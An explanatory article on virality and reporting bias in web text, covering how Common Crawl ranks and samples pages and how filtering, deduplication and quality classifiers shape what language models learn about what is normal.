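# Virality bias in web text and what language models take to be normal

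## What is virality bias in web text?

Virality bias is the overrepresentation in collected text of whatever attracted links, shares or discussion, relative to how often it occurs. It affects large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn about the world mainly from text, much of it from the web. People write about some events out of proportion to how often they happen, and share some pages far more readily than others. For example, thousands of pages may cover a plane crash, but hardly any cover a day when every plane landed safely. A model that treated its text as a representative sample of life would overestimate how common crashes are, and perhaps also murders, scandals and quarrels.

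### How a model could absorb the frequencies of its text

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Keeling and Street (2024) describe the procedure in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. For each stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the word that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers, ratings or rewards.

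Suppose the words "the cause of death was" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "murder" 300 times and "pneumonia" 20 times. A language model is usually trained to minimize a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Averaged over the 1,000 cases, this penalty is smallest when the model gives "murder" a probability of 0.3 and "pneumonia" 0.02. The number of people who died of either cause is not part of the calculation. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) accordingly treats pretraining as estimating a distribution over text. A perfect learner would recover the distribution that produced the text, including all its biases.

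Real models do more than count, though. A crime report and a table of mortality statistics call for different continuations, and a model trained on both can learn both patterns. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones could overcome some of the skew that earlier studies had repeatedly found in smaller ones. So a next-word predictor may absorb the frequencies of its training text without necessarily repeating them in every answer.

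A base rate is how common something is in a stated population, before anything is known about the particular case, and any misjudgement is measured against it. If 2 in 1,000 adults in a country have a disease, that is the base rate for an adult from that country. The rate will be different among hospital patients with a cough. Web text seldom comes with a stated population, since mentions of a disease mix patients, celebrities, fictional characters and advertisements.

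### From the event to the model

Between an event and a model's training text lie several steps, and each can favour some topics over others. A simple way to put them together is as a product:

share of a topic in the text ∝ f × w × c × k

Here f is the true frequency of the event, and w is the chance that somebody writes about an instance or, where one instance yields several articles, the average number of articles. c stands for the copies, links and replies that each article draws. k is the chance that a crawler (a program that fetches web pages, such as the one behind the public archive Common Crawl) finds a page and a filter keeps it. Only differences in w, c and k between topics matter, so a filter that discards nine pages in ten regardless of subject leaves the proportions unchanged.

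An invented example shows how fast the factors compound.

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 900 | 10 |
| Articles per death | 0.01 | 5 |
| Articles written | 9 | 50 |
| Appearances of each article | 1 | 4 |
| Pages in the text | 9 | 200 |

Cause A produces 90 deaths for every death from cause B, but the text contains only 9 pages about A for every 200 about B. The text therefore overstates B relative to A by a factor of 2,000. Anyone who used page counts to estimate deaths would attribute 96% of these deaths to B, when the right figure is about 1%.

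Most of that distortion arises before any copying. Articles per death differ by a factor of 500, and copying multiplies that by 4, so removing every duplicate would still leave cause B overstated 500-fold. The example also assumes that crawlers and filters treat both causes alike. If they kept pages about B twice as often, the distortion would double to 4,000.

Each factor in the product has to be an average over whatever survived the previous step. For example, copies have to be averaged per article, not per death. One notorious death may account for most of B's articles and nearly all of their copies, and an average over deaths would hide this. A link adds little text of its own but makes a page easier for a crawler to find, so most of its effect belongs in k. Counting it in full under c as well would count it twice.

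Distortions of this size also occur in real text. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares American transport statistics for 2006 with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. There were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the text contained 269,158 mentions of motorcycle crashes or accidents and 603,933 of plane crashes or accidents. These figures imply that plane crashes were overrepresented by a factor of roughly 2,700 relative to motorcycle crashes. The comparison is loose because the web pages also cover other years, other countries and fiction, and the phrase counts don't distinguish new articles from copies of old ones.

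### Reporting bias, unequal representation and falsehood

Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In their web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. They trace the gap to two habits. Speakers leave out what listeners already know, such as that a man has two legs. Speakers also choose what interests people, so a report on a forest fire covers the houses and not the chipmunks. Something unusual may still go unreported if it is trivial, such as a scratch on the left arm.

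In the product, reporting bias is part of w and can occur without popularity. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a 2026 study of models trained on pictures and captions, found that people who caption images systematically omit certain kinds of information, and that models trained on the captions reason poorly about those kinds. Virality bias differs in what happens afterwards, in c and in any effect popularity has on k. The two biases are hard to separate in practice, because an editor who expects a story to spread will commission more articles about it, which raises w before anyone has shared anything.

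Virality bias is separate from bias in who writes web text. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports estimates that the training data of the major commercial models are mostly English and largely American in origin, although the companies do not disclose the exact mix. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) notes that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately urban, and that users of the discussion site Reddit are mostly male, younger and liberal-leaning. Even if every group wrote in proportion to its numbers, shocking stories could still crowd out dull ones. A corpus of young men's private diaries would misrepresent humanity even though none of it had gone viral. The two biases interact because the people who use a site decide what becomes popular there.

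Virality bias can exist even when every page is true. If all 209 pages in the example above were accurate, fact-checking would remove none of them, and the sample would be just as misleading.

### Links, engagement and copies

"Popular" can refer to links between sites, to engagement with posts (likes, shares, replies) or to the number of copies of a text. Writers often conflate these measures, but they favor different material. The Berkman Klein Center's *Partisanship, Propaganda, and Disinformation* (2017), an analysis of the 2016 American election, ranked news outlets both by links from other media and by sharing on Twitter and Facebook. Thirteen prominent sites drew far more attention on Facebook than their links or Twitter shares would suggest, and the study described most of them as political clickbait. A corpus selected by links would have included less text from those sites than one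 selected by Facebook shares.

The gap looks even wider for single articles. A marketing study by Rayson (2015) found a correlation of 0.021 between an article's total shares and the number of domains linking to it. This figure probably understates the relationship, because it is a Pearson coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits, and a few articles with enormous counts can pull it towards zero.

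Engagement also combines different signals. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) gathered more than 150,000 image and video posts on X that users had flagged as misleading. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1% for its month. They divided each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all the posts, so a value of 1 means proportionate representation. AI-generated images scored 1.56, and genuine photographs with false captions scored 0.91. Yet the miscaptioned material drew relatively more reposts and replies, while the AI-generated material drew mainly likes. Because replies contain text that a crawler might collect and likes don't, a corpus of discussion threads could favour the miscaptioned material even though it was less viral by the overall count. Every post in the collection had been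 flagged, so the figures are no evidence of whether misleading posts spread further than accurate ones.

Copying affects the corpus most directly, because each retained copy adds text to train on. Gordon and Van Durme treated exact repetition as a separate distortion and used song lyrics as their example. A lyric may appear on thousands of sites that nobody links to or discusses.

The signals all favor certain kinds of content. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites earlier research finding that viral media tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety, and *Morality in the anthropocene* reviews evidence that posts in moral and emotional language are more likely to be shared than neutral ones. That evidence comes from engagement and may not apply to links or copies.

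### What "belief" means for a language model

The claim that a model believes murder is common could refer to at least three measurable things. The first is the probability the model assigns to "murder" as the next word. The second is the figure it gives when a user asks what fraction of deaths are murders. The third is its behaviour in a task. For example, a model asked to invent a hundred realistic death certificates might attribute far too many of the deaths to murder, even though it states the right fraction when asked.

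Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show why a model's next-word probabilities can differ from the probabilities of events. Say the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After the words "the coin landed on", a model's probability for "heads" reflects how people write about coins. If the model is asked to predict a toss, it does best to answer "heads" every time, which pushes the probability towards 1. The correct answer is 0.6 only if the model is asked for the chance of heads. They conclude that researchers who want the probabilities of events should ask for them directly, though they grant that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated. By their argument, a high next-word probability for "murder" could reflect accurate modelling of crime reporting rather than an error about the world.

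Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o could describe distributions better than it could sample from them. When told to produce answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, one answer per request, the model gave A in all 200 requests, though it returned 70 and 30 when told to describe the distribution. That test required little knowledge, since the prompt contained the numbers. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and measured the distance between the model's answers and the real results, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.46 when the model answered in character as a hundred different respondents and its answers were pooled, and 0.22 when it was asked for the whole distribution in a single request.

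Post-training seems to widen the split. Jang and colleagues measured how far outputs were from the requested distributions in OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every training stage. The average distance was 0.24 after pretraining and rose at each later stage, reaching 0.44. So lopsided answers from a finished assistant are weak evidence about its corpus, because post-training alone could have narrowed them.

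Keeling and Street argue that even if language models have something like degrees of confidence, the usual measures of confidence may not capture them. Identifying virality bias doesn't require settling this question, because a model's output can be too high or too low relative to a known base rate whether or not it reflects a belief.

### What people do and what they ought to do

The word "normal" is also ambiguous when applied to human conduct. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what people think one ought to do. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what they approve of. An experiment on littering shows the difference. The psychologists left handbills on the windscreens of cars in a parking garage and watched what the drivers did with them. When the floor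 was already covered in litter, 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. General disapproval of littering was the same in both cases, and only the evidence of what others did differed.

Text expresses both kinds of norm, but in different grammatical forms. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) contrasts "People never eat on the bus" with "You should not eat on the bus". An observer could check the first by counting, but not the second. A descriptive norm in this sense is only a frequency. Some philosophers define norms more narrowly. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adopts a definition that requires a community to actively maintain the pattern. Under this definition, animals that all drink at the only water hole in a dry landscape are not following a norm.

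Virality bias could damage the two kinds unequally. An outraged article about a man who abandoned his dog adds another case of abandonment to the corpus, but it also shows that people condemn the act. A model trained on many such articles might judge the conduct correctly and still overestimate how common it is. Human readers may face a similar problem. In a 2024 abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline and can give people false ideas of what others think.

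What a model treats as normal may also lean towards the ideal. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of some behaviour, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 behaviours, the first number fell on the ideal side of the average. But many of those numbers look like noise: the first numbers averaged 3.7 for calories eaten in a day and 3.6 for daily glances at a phone. Most of the ideals were lower than the averages, so almost any small number would have counted as a drift towards the ideal.

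Their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, used an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave the model a hundred people's weekly hours and a grade for each. The model gave the average accurately, but the first number it produced shifted towards whichever end the grades had marked as good. If real behaviours work the same way, a model that states the average correctly could still give an answer skewed towards the ideal when asked what is "normal".

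## How does Common Crawl decide which pages to collect?

Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit that gives away copies of pages from the public web. Gil Elbaz, who had sold a company to Google and then worked there, founded it in 2007 because he worried that Google's store of web data would shut out other firms. Common Crawl now says its archive holds over 300 billion pages, many of them repeat copies. Each monthly crawl is a sample, and it can include more pages from sites that many other sites link to. This selection is the crawler's part of k in the product f × w × c × k.

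### How much model training depends on it

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, covers 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them (64%) were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, and some developers disclosed too little for Baack to tell whether theirs were. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or word-pieces) in the text OpenAI gathered for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Its share of the text GPT-3 was trained on may have been different, because developers draw on some sources more often than others during training.

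Evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from open datasets. FineWeb, a widely used training set made from Common Crawl, includes crawls from 2025, according to *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (Mohanadasan, 2026), and Common Crawl stores NVIDIA's Nemotron set. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work for Common Crawl, call the archive the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets. They name model families such as GPT and Llama without specifying versions. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta also run their own crawlers, as Baack notes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, and leading companies increasingly keep their training data secret. Common Crawl's share of the training data for the leading models of 2026 is therefore unknown.

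### Three rankings since 2008

A crawler that followed every link would never finish. One monthly crawl of about 3 billion pages contains links to more than 25 billion addresses, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by the organisation's main crawl engineer. Common Crawl has used three rankings to choose among these addresses.

From 2008 to 2012, Common Crawl ran its own software and calculated PageRank, a method associated with Google that scores a page based on the scores of the pages that link to it. In 2013 it switched to Nutch, an open-source crawler, and relied on outside rankings. Blekko, a search-engine startup, donated rankings and metadata for 140 million sites and 22 billion pages, which Common Crawl hoped would help it avoid spam, pornography and pages over-optimized for search engines. IBM bought Blekko in 2015, and later donations of at most 400 million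 addresses were too small to keep the crawler supplied. Nagel dates the end of the Blekko phase to 2016.

Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked sites by harmonic centrality, which it calculates from its own map of links. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) describes a map of 385 million hosts with 2.5 billion links between them. A host is a full site name such as news.example.com, and its domain is example.com. Most developers use crawls from 2017 or later, so this is the ranking that matters most for language models. A training set that includes earlier crawls also reflects Blekko's choices.

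### How harmonic centrality works

Harmonic centrality scores a site by how easily the rest of the web can reach it:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over every other site y

Here d(y, x) is the number of links in the shortest path from site y to site x. A site that links to x directly adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

Suppose four sites each link to a hub, and the hub links to a fifth site. The hub scores 4, one point for each direct link. The fifth site scores 3, with 1 point from the hub and ½ from each of the four sites that link to the hub. No site links to those four, so they score 0. The fifth site has only one incoming link, but it scores nearly as high as the hub because that link comes from a site that several others link to.

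Common Crawl's own explanations are inconsistent about the direction of the links. Baack, who interviewed the crawl engineer, describes links towards the site, as above. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, writes on Common Crawl's behalf that a high-scoring domain can reach many others in few steps. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula without defining which way the distance runs. The difference matters, because counting outwards would put the four unlinked sites first:

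| | Counting links towards the site | Counting links outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth site | 3 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 1.5 |

Facebook's rank supports Baack's version. Burns lists Facebook among the highest-ranked domains, but Facebook blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages. The crawler can collect few of Facebook's outgoing links, so Facebook's rank must come mainly from other sites' links to it.

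Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because spammers find it harder to inflate with link farms, clusters of sites that exist to link to one another. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't weight each link by the linking site's own score or split that score among all the site's outgoing links. Spam still gets in. In October 2017, the crawler fetched 56 million pages from one link farm, 1.5% of that crawl.

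### From the address list to the archive

Nagel explained the procedure in a reply to Thrush (2022) in the mailing-list thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Each crawl starts from a database of addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Common Crawl adds addresses from three sources, whose sizes Nagel gives in his slides. Links in the previous crawl provide about 4 billion addresses. A one-day scouting crawl from the home pages of 40 million sites provides another 1.5 billion. Sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers, provide about 4 billion more. Chance and rank both affect which addresses enter the database, and Common Crawl drops any address that its crawler has not come across for 13 months.

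Common Crawl calculates the ranks of sites from three monthly crawls and uses them to steer the next three. It then gives each address in the database a priority:

priority = page score + bonus for each day since the last fetch − deduction for each day since the address was last seen − penalties for missing or unchanged pages

Pages that the crawler has never fetched get a larger bonus. If the bonus were 0.1 a day, a page with a score of 4 that had waited 60 days would match a page with a score of 10 that the crawler had just fetched. A small number of very high-scoring pages therefore appear in almost every crawl, while others have to wait.

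Each domain also has a page limit that depends on its rank. In 2022 a top domain could contribute up to 35 million addresses, with at most 150,000 from any one host. A domain ranked below 64 million, or one new to the crawler, could contribute up to 1,000, with at most 800 per host. The crawler takes a domain's pages in order of priority and skips the rest once it reaches the limit.

These limits affect large sites far more than small ones. Suppose two archives each keep 100,000 pages on a single host. The budget would cover every page of an archive on a top domain but at most 800 pages of one on an obscure domain, a 125-fold difference in k. Two 500-page sites would both fit within their budgets, whatever their ranks.

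Politeness rules limit how many pages the crawler can collect from the biggest sites. It waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so in a two-week crawl it can fetch at most about 242,000 pages from any one host. Partly for this reason, Common Crawl warns that its page counts tend to underrepresent highly ranked domains relative to their importance.

Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest crawl collected 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million domains, an average of 64 per domain. About 768 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so roughly 65% of the pages were return visits. The same calculation gives 62% for the October crawl (*October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and 73% for the September crawl (*September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). In 2023 the crawl engineer told Baack that return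 visits made up around half of the pages.

Paris and colleagues modelled the turnover of domains across 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. In their best fit, every crawl reaches a permanent core of about 40% of domains, plus about 78% of the changing remainder. On those figures, the core makes up 46% of the domains in any single crawl, so it is only slightly overrepresented. Differences in the number of pages per domain could produce a much larger skew. The two-part model is a simplification, and the researchers found signs that the remainder is a mixture of more and less stable sites.

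### Does the ranking favour viral pages?

The ranking favours well-linked sites, which only partly overlaps with favouring viral content. Common Crawl's link map includes links to images, fonts and code, so a company that supplies fonts to other sites can rank highly without anyone discussing it. Heavy sharing on social media does not raise a site's rank unless it leads to links.

A domain's score is also the same for all its pages, so a newspaper's story about a shark attack gets the same boost as its report on the town's drainage budget. If the crawl used only this score, it would overrepresent newspapers without favouring their sensational stories.

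Common Crawl also uses signals about individual pages. In *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files*, Patel (2020) asked whether it had ever built a link map of pages. Nagel replied that it had not, because one monthly crawl links to some 50 billion addresses and ranking them all would be too laborious. Instead, Common Crawl passes each domain's score down to its pages, either by counting the links that point to each page or by using OPIC, in which each page, starting from the home page, divides its score among the pages it links to.

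Either method could favour a viral story. Say a home page has a score of 100 and links to 50 stories, which get 2 points each. If one of those stories links to 20 older reports, each report gets 0.1. A shark attack story linked from the home page would then start with 20 times the score of a drainage report two clicks away. With link counts, a much-discussed story would gain from every page that linked to it. The advantage matters most on large sites, which have more pages than the crawl budget covers.

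A second page-level signal is how often a page changes. Common Crawl (2026) said in July that its crawler estimates this and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. A page with a busy comment section might therefore get more visits than a static one. Most of those visits would collect near-copies of the same page, which developers may later remove.

So viral pages could gain an advantage this way, but the size of that advantage is unknown. Common Crawl's accounts of its ranking mention links, dates and the results of earlier fetches, but not shares, likes or page views. They also don't compare the pages the crawler fetched with those it skipped on the same site. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* wished for independent measurements of such choices. As an alternative to ranking by links, researchers have built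 a crawler that ranks pages by their estimated value for training.

Since 2016 Common Crawl has run a separate news crawler, which limits the effect of virality on the main archive. The news crawler follows news feeds continuously because a monthly schedule doesn't suit news. Only one of the 47 models in Baack's review used its data.

### Sites that block the crawler

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Facebook has long used it to keep Common Crawl out. The New York Times now does too, and has pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles from the existing archives. Baack expected more publishers to follow as they tried to stop AI companies from training on their work.

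Some blocking happens without the site owner's knowledge. Burns (2026) warns in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that the default settings of content delivery networks and web firewalls, services that sit between a site and its visitors, now silently turn away AI crawlers. Stanford HAI's announcement of a Common Crawl talk, *Common Crawl Foundation Preserving Humanity's Knowledge and Making It Accessible*, names robots.txt exclusions, legal demands and bot defences as the three main threats to open web data, and says that two of them are hidden from the public.

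The exclusions can reduce virality bias in some ways and increase it in others. They remove much of the material that spreads fastest, since large parts of social media are missing from the archive. They can also remove discussion from sites that let the crawler collect their other pages. In Nagel's slides, for example, the robots.txt file of the German newspaper *Die Zeit* blocks crawlers in general from its comment threads. A viral post may then reach the corpus only through articles about it, which would raise w, the number of articles per event, instead of c. But when a newspaper with its own reporters blocks the crawler, sites that rewrite its stories may remain. If those sites pick the most shareable stories, the news left in the archive would be more skewed than before.

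Blocking also hides links. Baack points out that if the only link to a page is in a Facebook post, the crawler will never discover the page by following links. A community that organises mainly on Facebook could be almost absent from the archive even if its own websites are open to everyone.

### Languages and regions

English is by far the most common language in the archive. Nagel's slides give these shares of pages:

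| Language | 2018 (%) | 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| Russian | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| German | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Chinese | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Japanese | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| French | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Spanish | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Malayalam | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By June 2026 the English share had fallen to roughly 41%, according to Burns. On these figures English is the largest group but not a majority, although Baack writes in the conference paper that most of the content is English. Malayalam, which tens of millions of people speak in southern India, accounted for about one page in 4,800 in 2022.

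The crawler causes some of the imbalance towards English. Its requests list American English as the preferred language and come from a data centre in Virginia, so a site with several language versions may serve the English one. Distance also matters, because sites that respond quickly have an advantage. In Nagel's measurements, addresses ending in .cn took nearly three times as long per kilobyte as those ending in .us. Nobody knows the true mix of languages on the web, so it is uncertain how far English is overrepresented.

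Regional shares are harder to establish. Common Crawl reports them by country-code ending, such as .de or .jp, but a page ending in .com could come from anywhere. Language and region also help determine whose viral stories a model is trained on. A scandal that fills the English-language press for a week will leave far more pages in the archive than one that fills the Malayalam press.

### What Common Crawl says about its own sample

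Common Crawl's staff reject the frequent description of the archive as a copy of the internet. The crawl engineer told Baack that it was "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist, though he thought it "reasonably representative", meaning that it contained a lot of relevant material. The director called it an "academic sampling of the web". Allison (2025) asked in *CC as % of the web?* what share of the open web the archive covered. The researcher Henry Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because the web has become effectively boundless.

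If the web has no definite size, no sample can match it page for page. In *List of 1,000 websites*, Hamilton (2022) asked for a list of addresses that represented the web evenly. Nagel replied that Common Crawl samples pages partly at random and partly by link centrality, that it avoids spam, and that crawling from North America adds some bias. He left Hamilton to decide whether the sample was sufficiently even. His slides conclude that the crawls are "not free of collection bias".

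The preference for well-linked sites is deliberate. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk, which users would have to filter out. Baack objects that automatic ranking by links makes pages from digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear, and suggests that these communities could help choose what to crawl. Both may be right, since low-ranked pages include spam as well as the websites of small communities, and a link count doesn't distinguish between them. The choice is also hard to undo later because, as Paris and colleagues observe, no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

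### Marketers and the ranks

Search-engine marketers have begun to treat harmonic centrality as a way to get sites into language models' training data. Burns describes a free tool by the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt that lets site owners look up the ranks of about 18 million domains. The reasoning is that a higher rank brings more frequent crawling, which puts more copies in the archive and gives the site more weight in training data. As evidence, Burns notes that Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia lead the ranking and are also among the sites that language models cite most often.

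That correlation is weak evidence for an effect of training. Burns thinks that genuine authority is probably the main cause and overrepresentation in training data only a possible one. Citations of Facebook can hardly depend on Common Crawl, which can fetch few if any of its pages. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Burns reports preliminary figures from the marketer Brie Moreau showing that AI systems cited the top Google result 46–48% of the time and the tenth about 20% of the time, which suggests that live search rankings matter a good deal.

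The marketers could still change the archive. Burns advises that one link from a site in the web's well-connected core may help a domain more than dozens from isolated sites, as it did for the fifth site in the example above. If enough companies pay for such links, harmonic centrality will increasingly reflect marketing budgets, and Common Crawl will collect more of the pages those companies promote.

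## How do filtering, duplicate removal and mixing change what a model reads?

Most crawled pages never reach a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules, such as those that remove pages with spam phrases or heavy repetition, left 38.8 billion, and duplicate removal left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. Developers also score pages for quality and decide how often the model will read each kind of text. These steps determine the rest of k, the chance that a page is found and kept, and duplicate removal also lowers c, the number of copies.

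### Votes and citations as marks of quality

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training text for GPT-2, released in 2019. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus, WebText, as including only non-Wikipedia pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. This low threshold screened out links that nobody liked without requiring the rest to be widely popular. It also treated a link with 3 karma the same as one with 30,000.

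Even so, WebText looked quite different from an ordinary crawl. OpenAI never released it, so researchers study a public replica called OpenWebText. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, compared the replica with ukWac, a crawl of British sites. An automatic classifier labelled 42% of OpenWebText pages as argument and 2% as promotion, compared with 19% and 11% in ukWac. Crime and American politics were among the largest topics in OpenWebText. Selecting pages by Reddit votes seems to have brought in more opinion and less advertising, although some of the difference may arise because ukWac dates from 2005 and covers a single country.

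GPT-3's developers extended this selection to the whole crawl. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, they trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave every page a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI kept a page if a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values, exceeded 1 minus the score. The chance of survival is therefore

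P(keep) = (2 − score)^(−α)

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. If α is 9, for example, a page with a score of 0.75 has a 13% chance of survival and a page with a score of 0.40 has a 1.5% chance. Popularity now worked at second hand. A page that nobody had ever shared could get through if its wording resembled that of pages Reddit users had voted for.

For its 2023 model LLaMA, Meta used a classifier to select pages similar to those Wikipedia cites. Wikipedia's editors cite pages to support claims, whether or not those pages are being widely shared, so this filter depended less on popularity than GPT-3's did. But Wikipedia covers notable events, so its references probably include many reports of plane crashes and very few of safe landings.

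### What GPT-3's filter rewards

Gururangan and colleagues tested this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as good examples and 240 million words of Common Crawl as bad ones. The classifier told the two apart with 92% accuracy on text outside its training data. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they cover many subjects and each school's location can be matched to census data.

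The subject of an article made a large difference. For 10,000 opinion pieces, the researchers estimated how each topic changed the quality score relative to food, holding length and the use of pronouns constant:

| Topic | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Trump and the presidential election | +35 |
| Sport | +25 |
| People, women and media | +20 |
| Music | +11 |
| Film | +6 |
| School and college | −4 |
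| Christmas and clothes | −6 |

Under the survival rule above, a rise of 35 points, from 0.40 to 0.75, makes a page about nine times as likely to get through. Such a filter therefore gives more weight to subjects that already dominate national news, whether or not the individual article was popular. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. A school's surroundings had smaller effects. Articles from a school in an area with 17 percentage points more college graduates scored only about 1 point higher, though the effects of wealth, education and city location added up.

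The filter's scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good factual record and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. So an invented scandal written like a news report could pass as easily as a true one. These results all concern the filter's scores, since the study did not train language models on the text that passed.

### Rules that ignore popularity

Many newer pipelines first filter pages using fixed rules about length, symbols, repetition and the share of common English words. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose pages such filters discard. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and inferred each owner's interests, occupation and location from that page. They then ran another randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters.

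One set of filtering rules, from DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 40% from online shops, but only 19% from legal sites. Removal rates differed less between regions, at 31% for East Asia and 26% for Northern Europe. When Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from the heavily filtered groups, they found lists of product names and pages that had probably relied on pictures.

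These rules don't use votes or links, but they can still raise the share of news and commentary because both consist of ordinary prose. The effect is modest. Legal sites kept 81% of their pages and fashion sites kept 53%, a ratio of 1.5, while articles per death differed by a factor of 500 in the invented example of causes A and B. The *AboutMe* study also found that some quality classifiers act as topic filters, which is consistent with the results from the school newspapers.

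### The DCLM classifier

*DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, compared hundreds of ways to build a training set. Its best filter still uses Reddit votes, but on explanations instead of links. About half of the filter's good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers. The rest come from the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers paired each question with its top-scoring answer if the answer scored at least 5 and the question had at least three comments. They used random web pages as the bad examples. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble the good ones.

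Models trained on the result averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks. The average was 34.7 when the researchers used a newer collection of Reddit-linked pages as the good examples, and 37.5 when they used a mixture like GPT-3's. At least by these tests, well-liked links had become a poor guide to useful training text.

The researchers also tested link popularity directly by sorting pages into fifths by the PageRank of their host and training a model on each fifth. All five models scored lower (26.1 to 27.3) than one trained on a random sample (27.8), and the model trained on the best-linked fifth scored lowest. The gaps are small enough that chance may explain some of them. Still, the result gives developers no reason to add to the preference for well-linked sites that harmonic centrality already creates in the crawl.

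*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) examined how the DCLM classifier scores pages. Words such as "Why", "Question:" and "Answer:" raise a page's score, while "Posted" and "Comments" lower it. Reddit's share of the characters was at most about 0.06% in a random sample of the web text and 0.53% after DCLM's filter, at least eight times as much. Reddit was among the 15 largest sources after filtering, as were Stack Overflow, Slashdot and Hacker News, where users also rate one another's posts. The New York Times and the Washington Post were in the top 15 in the random sample but not after filtering.

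This filter may actually penalize news. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found well-written, informative pages that the classifier had given no chance of being high quality, and suggests that the classifier learned to associate the format of a news article with low quality. The filter therefore probably reduces the share of breaking news and increases the share of discussion sites. Within a discussion site, a famous thread has no direct advantage over an ignored one, because the classifier scores only the text and doesn't use vote counts.

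### Does an educational filter remove sensational text?

Penedo and colleagues took another approach with FineWeb-Edu, a selection from their FineWeb corpus. They used the language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page earned points for relevance to a curriculum, coherence and clear writing. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. This reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Some developers now combine approaches. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, uses the DCLM classifier alongside another that takes educational value into account.

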